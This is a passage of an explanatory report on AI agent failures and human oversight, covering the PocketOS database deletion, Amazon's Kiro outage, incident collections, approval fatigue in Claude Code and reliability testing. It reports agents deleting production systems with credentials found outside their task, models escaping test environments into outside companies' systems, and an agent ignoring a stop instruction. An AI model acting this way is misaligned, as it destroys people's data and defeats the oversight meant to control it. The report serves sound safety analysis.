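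After the breach, Salesloft replaced its credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems, improved its logs and cut privileges to the minimum each job needed. It hasn't published results showing how much these changes reduced the risk.

A customer can test some of this during a pilot. An engineer at the furniture shop could copy the agent's token to another computer and see whether the order database accepts it. The shop could also revoke all the agent's access and time how long the order database, the warehouse and the mailing list each take to start refusing its requests. If the warehouse still accepts requests the next day, the shop has found a token it forgot to cancel.

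## Deleted production systems: PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro

A coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database using a token it had found in a file while working on something else. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no attacker was involved, unlike in the Drift case, where the thief who robbed Drift's customers spent months getting to the tokens.

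### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday, 24 April 2026, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them.

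The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details didn't match the ones the system required. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. That required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single delete command through Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. The API carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

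The volume held the production database. Railway also kept PocketOS's ordinary backups there, so the deletion erased both in nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM based partly on an interview with Crane, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane called this a confession, and many headlines repeated the word. But a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation. The explanation may be right, but it isn't a record of what produced the decision, so the command that Railway received is better evidence.

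The agent also quoted one of its safety rules, which banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a command to a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but the agent could have misread or ignored that too. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits.

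By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored service to its customers from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild newer reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

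### What Railway recovered, and whose token it was

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he still believed three months of data might be lost for good. Railway recovered the data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

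Railway had a second set of copies, the "disaster backups" it keeps at another site in case a data centre fails, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's command went to an old part of the API that also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable to the customer. Once Cooper was in touch with Crane, restoring the data took 30 minutes. PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days, mostly because nobody had established that a usable copy existed.

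Crane and Abdelwahab, the two parties with direct knowledge, agree that the token was for Railway. Crane writes that he created it to add and remove custom web domains, and Abdelwahab writes that the agent found it on the user's machine. In the press, Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key instead. Other reports confuse the companies. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, and Mallett (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor.

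Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why a token for managing domains could delete a database. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power and that he got no warning of this. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one gave access to everything in the account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

A narrower token might not have been enough. Apart from a login method meant for outside apps, the options Abdelwahab describes limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but don't limit which actions it allows. A token for staging alone should have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to change domains on the live site, a token limited to production could still have allowed an agent to delete the production volume.

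### Thirteen hours at Amazon

Amazon had a similar problem four months earlier. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

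Reuters' *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026) dates the newspaper's report to 20 February 2026. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was not AI but user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program uses while doing a job). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, which The Decoder places in mainland China. Amazon received no customer enquiries about the interruption.

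Amazon also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro requests authorization before taking any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. The more specific claim that Kiro itself chose to delete the environment rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

There may also have been an earlier outage. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that this event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then published a statement calling the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". GeekWire later added a clarification from an AWS spokesperson that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore mainly about which part of the company had the outage,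 and the public knows little about its cause.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week, including one of six hours that blocked checkout. The company held a mandatory meeting about recent outages, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly and that AI-written code did not cause it, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. These outages are weak evidence about Kiro, because an agent's deletion and an engineer's reliance on bad advice from an AI tool need different safeguards.

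### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the December interruption, whoever was using the role, but a different decision by Kiro would have prevented it too. The deletion happened because Kiro chose it and the role allowed it, so calling it "user error, not AI error" leaves out Kiro's choice.

Amazon's stronger argument is that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Testing that would require knowing how often a person with the same permissions and problem would delete the environment. Engineers do delete and rebuild systems, which can be a sensible repair when nobody is using them, but an AWS engineer would probably have known that customers were using this one.

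The engineer would normally also have needed a colleague's approval. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions, and that the engineers in both incidents hadn't required a second person's approval for the changes. A colleague who read a plan to delete a live environment might well have objected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which should catch mistakes by both people and agents.

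At PocketOS, a tired developer could also have confused two volumes with the same name. But a developer with the wrong login for a test system seems less likely to search unrelated files for a token and then delete a volume, since asking a colleague for the right login would have been easier. Abdelwahab argues that people understand the difference between staging and production even when an API treats them alike, and that they tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake. He offers no measurements, and his company has a reason to draw attention to the agent. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group concerned with logins and permissions, instead calls the model "incidental" and blames the token.

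Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but neither side has published error rates. Even if the rates were equal, a bad permission could be more dangerous with an agent because the agent can work faster. Suppose people and agents both delete the wrong system in one of every 10,000 repairs. An engineer who does 20 repairs a week would make that mistake about once in ten years, while an agent that does 400 a week would make it about every six months.

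A company could compare engineers and agents directly by giving them copies of the same broken system, with the same permissions and instructions. It would need many trials, because a few deletions could all be made by agents by chance. If engineers and agents each made 100 attempts and were equally likely to delete the system, and there were five deletions in total, agents would make all five about 3% of the time. The engineers would also have to believe the system was live, since people are less careful with something they know is a copy.

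### Which failures a pilot could have found

Four things went wrong at PocketOS, and at least three of them had a counterpart at Amazon.

| Layer | PocketOS | Amazon | Test during a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision | Deleted storage to fix a login problem | Deleted and recreated a live environment, according to the Financial Times | Stage the same problem many times |
| Scope of the permission | A token for domains could control the whole account | The role was broader than expected | Try forbidden actions with every credential the agent can reach |
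| Confirmation | The API deleted the volume at once | No second person approved the change | Delete a dummy system and see whether anything intervenes |
| Backups | The visible copies disappeared with the data | No reported loss of data | Restore the dummy system |

PocketOS could have checked the last three in one exercise. An engineer could have created an empty volume, backed it up, deleted it with the token meant for domains and tried to restore it. They would have learned that the token could delete storage, that Railway asked for no confirmation and that the ordinary backups were deleted along with the volume. The results would hold for any AI model, as with the furniture shop's test of its database limits.

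Someone would have had to think of trying a domain token on a database, though, and Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. A more reliable method is to search the agent's computer for every token, including forgotten ones, and test what each can do. At Amazon, the engineers would have had to test the exact role that Kiro used in production, because a pilot with a correctly configured role would have passed without revealing the fault.

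The agent's decision is harder to test because it depends on a problem that may seldom occur. Suppose the agent meets a credential mismatch in one of every 50 tasks and responds to one in 200 of those by deleting something. It would then delete something once in 10,000 tasks, and an ordinary pilot of 500 tasks would have about a 5% chance of showing it. If the team staged the mismatch in all 500 tasks, the chance would rise to

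1 − (1 − 1/200)^500 ≈ 0.92.

The test would also need a dummy token somewhere the agent could find it. Without one, the agent might decide to delete the volume but be unable to, and a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would record a pass.

Testing the right agent matters too. Crane reports that Cooper first told him that the deletion should not have been possible and that Railway had "evals for this". Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of Railway's own agent, which works with a fixed set of tools and submits destructive changes to the user for review. If Cooper meant those tests, they could not have predicted the deletion, because Cursor was a different agent and sent its command straight to the API.

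The same gap affects some of the safeguards. Railway recommends that agents connect through a special server that uses short-lived tokens and a limited set of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That may be true, but Cursor didn't connect through it, and an agent that finds a powerful token in a file can still bypass the server.

Railway also extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions, which gives users time to undo them, to the API that Cursor used. If the API had had that delay in April, the database would probably still have gone offline, but Crane, who was at his computer when customers started texting him, could have reversed the deletion the same afternoon. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the loss within two days, as might happen with an archive that people open once a month.

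Crane would rather have a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent to a person's phone. Typing "DELETE" wouldn't be enough, since an agent can do that too. A code would have stopped the deletion before customers lost anything, provided the person read the message before approving it. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this protects a system only while the setting stays on, and users often loosen an agent's restrictions as they come to trust it.

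A staging environment is supposed to keep mistakes from reaching customers, but even AI companies have had trouble maintaining that separation. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems, one of which went undetected for months. Meta disclosed a similar breach of an outside company. A company planning a pilot therefore shouldn't assume that a test environment will keep an agent out of live systems.

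### Why 188 incidents do not give a failure rate

Cyera, a data security company, has tried to collect such cases. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and sort them into groups, and Cyera's researchers then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

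Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data or secrets, and 137 of damage such as deletions, outages and financial losses. These add up to 218, which doesn't match either total. Some cases may belong to more than one group, but they don't explain the difference. In the largest subgroup, with 65 cases, an agent deleted data, code or other resources. Most of these cases involved coding agents working without a confirmation step.

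Some of the individual descriptions are also doubtful. The report was published a month after Railway recovered the data, but it still describes some of PocketOS's recent data as permanently lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, also records "significant data loss". A collection built from early news reports can easily miss a correction that arrives two days later. Halamish and Tokarev also repeat the claim of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial.

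They also define damage by an AI system broadly. One example is a leak of customer records from the Sears chatbot, which they attribute to a publicly accessible database or API. A badly secured database can leak a chatbot's conversations even if the chatbot does nothing wrong. Other examples come from individual users' complaints on GitHub. In one, Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of the user's own wallets without permission. If the user described this correctly, Claude Code overstepped, but the incident was much smaller than the loss of a company's database.

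Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promotes Agent Guardian, a product the company launched that summer. Cyera therefore benefits from reporting many cases and a rising trend, though this doesn't make the cases false. Readers can check the well-known cases against other accounts, but it is much harder to check how Cyera chose 344 records from more than 7,000, or how often its researchers overruled Claude's sorting.

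Even a perfect collection couldn't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without causing any. The number of public reports is roughly

reports = agent tasks × share that cause damage × share of damage that becomes public.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the wider use of coding agents, which fits the formula. If agents carry out a million tasks in one year, one in 10,000 causes damage, and 10% of those incidents become public, there will be ten reports. If agents carry out ten million tasks the next year and 20% of the incidents become public, the same failure rate will produce 200 reports. Even if the failure rate had halved, there would be 100.

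Deletions may also make up a larger share of the collection than of all damage by agents, because a deleted database is hard to hide from customers. A company can quietly correct a wrong permission, and it may never notice a false record. Halamish and Tokarev expect data exposures and access problems to be underreported.

Surveys usually have the wrong denominator for this question. In a survey by the research firm EMA, about two-thirds of enterprises had seen an agent exceed its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Like Sinch's figure on withdrawals, this is a share of companies, not of tasks.

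Reports have kept coming since Cyera's collection ended. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased months of work on a finished season. These cases show that agents with enough access can still delete valuable work, but they don't show whether this happens more or less often than it did in April.

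A hosting company could produce a better estimate from its own logs. With a 48-hour delay on every deletion, it could count how many deletions agents request and how many of those the owners undo. If owners reversed 30 of 100,000 deletions by agents and 10 of 100,000 by people, that would be evidence that agents make this mistake more often. The count would miss bad deletions that nobody noticed in time and include some that owners reversed because they changed their minds. The host would also need to tell agents from people, which it can't do when an agent uses its owner's token.

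## How human approval weakens with use: the Claude Code data

Jer Crane wanted a person to confirm any deletion before an agent could carry it out. Coding agents already ask for confirmation in many cases. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default showed an approval prompt, which asked the user to allow or refuse the next action, before it ran a command or changed a file. These prompts protect a system only if people read them, and people tend to read them less closely as they repeat, a decline called approval fatigue. Nurses tired of the sepsis model's alerts in a similar way, but ignoring an alert left the patient's care unchanged, whereas approving a prompt without reading it lets the agent act.

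### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

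The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with automated checks, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that they blocked.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If a tester and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode caught alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, which were probably harder for people to recognise too. A company therefore can't count on a hurried reviewer to catch what the automated check misses.

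Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue during the session explains only a small part of why testers let so many dangerous commands through. If they had kept up the 17% rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving everything, and others may not have understood the command.

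The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Someone who approves at a glance gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one, so the late group may have included a larger share of hasty testers. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared in each session.

### Why people miss rare events

Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norman Mackworth recreated the problem in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report its rare double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly,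 a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also tried several remedies. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A company that reminds its developers to read prompts carefully is relying on the same kind of urging.

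Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, while an approval prompt usually stays on the screen until the user answers it, so the comparison isn't exact. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for cancer screening, where a radiologist can look at an image as long as necessary. Research on such searches has found a different problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

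In the key experiment, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in radiologists and airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it. Dangerous commands may appear in fewer than 1% of prompts. In an airport-scanner game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

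Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss rare targets. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target without more evidence, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in willingness, so the average shift may be too high.

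Suppose, for example, that a reviewer gives every command a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Harmless commands score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands blocked | Total mistakes in 1,000 prompts |
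|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 67 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 9 |

At the higher threshold, the reviewer can recognise danger as well as before but misses more than four times as many dangerous commands. Total mistakes fall sharply, so a person who wants to be right as often as possible will drift towards the higher threshold. But wrongly approving a command can destroy a company's database, which is far worse than the ten-second delay that wrongly blocking one may cause.

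Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every search whether they were right. Developers get a rough version of this feedback when they approve a command and nothing goes wrong, which gives them another reason to approve the next one.

The testers' block rate in Anthropic's experiment may have fallen from 17% to 5% because they grew tired, or because they had learned from 50 harmless prompts that danger was unlikely. Anthropic could test which by giving some testers a half-hour break just before the dangerous command. If tiredness were the cause, their block rate should recover. If they had learned to expect harmless commands, a break would probably do little, and a company would have to change how often people see a prompt worth refusing.

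### Accepted commands and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people accept 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest were what the user wanted, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%.

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a whole plan before it starts work. By contrast, users reject 39% of these plans, so they are evidently willing to read what the agent proposes and disagree when the decision is about their project. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in an otherwise good plan. Anthropic could test this by changing one step of a plan, as it changed one command in the experiment.

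People are better at refusing individual actions in some conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

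The two results fit the research on rare targets, since unwanted actions made up 39% of Yan's prompts. But Yan's prompts were also in plain language, and participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes on average. In another group, a model approved eight of the actions automatically, so people saw only ten prompts, including all seven unwanted actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, so having fewer prompts didn't make them stricter, though eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

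### From tired clicks to standing permissions

A user who is tired of prompts can also turn them off. One developer interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that constant approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, click "don't ask again", or switch off prompts for a whole session.

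By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, which can start programs and move or delete files. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

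Many of the rules allow far more than the developers who wrote them probably meant. A developer who is tired of approving a test written in Python might allow every command that starts Python. But a Python program can also delete a folder or send a file to a stranger, so the rule is nearly as broad as permission to run anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules of the Python kind, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of only those with rules, about 24% of active users had given Claude Code almost unlimited access to the shell.

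This is permission growth, the gradual widening of what an agent may read, change or delete. Mackworth's observers recovered after a break, and a rested developer may read prompts properly again, but the rules they wrote because of fatigue still apply. The agent can use those rules in a different task, where the developer might have refused the same command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they remain in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

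*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects such choices to actual damage. It examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (a few reports evidently involved both problems). One prompt was a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but can contain any instructions. Like Cyera's collection, these reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage.

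Tired employees could also have led the furniture shop to raise its agent's $50 refund limit. Suppose they review 40 larger refund requests a day and refuse two in the first month. After seeing 1,198 of 1,200 requests approved, a manager might reasonably conclude that the agent is reliable and the reviews are a waste of time, and let it issue those refunds alone. But the approval rate could equally be that high because nobody was reading the requests.

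### Does attention decline, or move?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a more favourable explanation of the same habits. It compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that experienced users watch the agent's work and step in when something needs correcting, so their greater use of automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean they have given up oversight.

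That is plausible, because someone who knows a tool well may be better at noticing when it is going wrong. But interruptions could rise even if people stopped the agent less often overall. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Once the prompts are off, the main way to stop it is to interrupt. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced group may also be unusual, because the users in this comparison had all signed up since 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day or more.

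The reasons people interrupt Claude give a better idea of where their attention goes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic also lists users having enough help to continue, wanting to take the next step themselves and changing their minds about the task, but not Claude being about to do something dangerous.

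Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. When asked why they stepped in, 65% chose misunderstandings of the task or a wrong direction, and 34% chose risky or destructive commands. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of these reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

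This makes sense if developers see the code as the product and the commands as steps towards it. But a command can delete a database or reveal a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even an excellent code review can miss the damage. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't make up for it by checking actions more closely or using more safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users might hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

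People report paying more attention to risky requests. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. If they really do this, approving routine commands quickly is a sensible way to save attention for the few risky ones.

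Anthropic's experiment tests that defence fairly directly. Each tester saw a command that deserved attention among many that didn't, and 86.4% approved it. People probably do shift their attention as they gain experience, but mainly towards whether the agent is doing the right job. A developer who notices after ten minutes that Claude has misunderstood the task can stop it and lose little, but would have had only nine seconds to stop the deletion at PocketOS. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and carry on after she told it to stop.

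### How strong is the case for automated approval?

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers have at work, because they weren't using their own code and deleting a file in the test environment wouldn't have harmed them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Developers working on live systems would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even three times that rate would be about 41%, less than half of auto mode's 89%.

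Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans, alongside the prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs. A research vendor recorded the testers' choices, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge whether the danger was equally clear to people and to the automated check. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

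An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), reports some of the missing figures. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed and can't show whether people would have done better or worse than the check.

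Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Another model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose the modes themselves, so the groups may have been doing different work. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would have involved more production systems, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious. Some of the harmful actions in those sessions may also have run under a standing rule that allowed them without a prompt.

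Looking only at flagged sessions can also make auto mode seem safer by comparison than it is. Suppose the two modes cause serious harm equally often, and the safety system flags every session with serious harm but flags harmless sessions more often in auto mode. A smaller share of the flagged sessions in auto mode would then involve serious harm, even though the two modes are equally likely to cause it.

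| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The percentages match Anthropic's even though neither mode is safer. This could happen if the system flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous command, or if longer sessions were more likely to be flagged. To rule this out, Anthropic could randomly assign users to one of the modes and measure harm per task across all their sessions, flagged or not.

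The controlled experiment is much better evidence than this comparison, but it supports only the conclusion that auto mode is probably safer than a person who clicks through dozens of prompts. Willison accepted this but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. People may also have fewer chances to notice what it misses. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

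The experiment didn't test careful review by someone who knows the system and has only one important change to examine. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company that follows this advice has to keep approval requests for these changes separate from routine ones, because an employee who has just approved 50 harmless commands may treat a high-stakes one the same way.

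### Testing the reviewer as well as the agent

Most deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey rely on people to check their outputs, so a pilot often tests the agent and its reviewers together. In the move to production, the reviewers are likely to change more than the agent. During a pilot, they may be the people who built the agent, and they expect to find faults.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent proposes a badly wrong refund once in every 1,000 tasks, or ten times a day in production, and an employee has to approve each refund. If employees stayed as alert as a pilot reviewer who catches 90% of these mistakes, about one a day would get through. If they caught only 5%, like the testers late in a session, nine or ten would get through each day, even though the agent was just as reliable.

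The shop can measure this by planting fake refund requests that an attentive employee should refuse, and making sure no money moves if someone approves one. It should do so during the pilot and again several months after launch, with the employees who do the job and at their normal workload. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, it would need about 100 planted requests each time.

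The planted requests might also keep employees more alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets when they became rare again. If the shop stopped planting requests after the test, employees might return to their old habits, and the measured rate would then overstate their performance.

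## Testing an agent many times before release: reliability profiles and READY

Agents, like employees, can handle the same case differently from one time to the next. If the furniture shop gives its agent the same email twice, the agent may issue a refund the first time and refuse it the second. A pilot that runs each task once can't show this inconsistency.

### Two agents with the same success rate

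Suppose agents A and B each succeed on 90% of runs. Agent A always gets nine-tenths of the tasks right and always fails the other tenth. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. If a team runs every task eight times, A gets 90% of the tasks right every time. For B, the share is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

A pilot finds A's failures more easily than B's. If the pilot includes every task that A can't do, running each one once will reveal them all. Engineers can then repeat each failure until they find the cause, or send those tasks to a person. B will also fail about a tenth of the tasks on the first run, but it will pass most of them when an engineer runs them again. The tasks that B passed are just as likely to fail on the next run as the ones it failed. To have a 95% chance of seeing B fail a particular task, the team would need to run that task 29 times.

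Repeating tests doesn't help with a cause of failure that the pilot leaves out. With a fixed number of test runs, more repetition also means less variety. For example, 1,000 runs could cover 1,000 emails once or 125 emails eight times. Many teams can't easily do either because they have no benchmark set, as was the case for 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed.

### Four dimensions of reliability

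Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear power to score agents on four dimensions instead of one success rate.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Injected tool failures, changed data formats and reworded each instruction five ways |
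| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | Had a language model look for violations and grade them |

For consistency of results, each task gets a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.64. With only five runs, an erratic agent tends to score too high. One that succeeded half the time would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because five results are often lopsided by chance.

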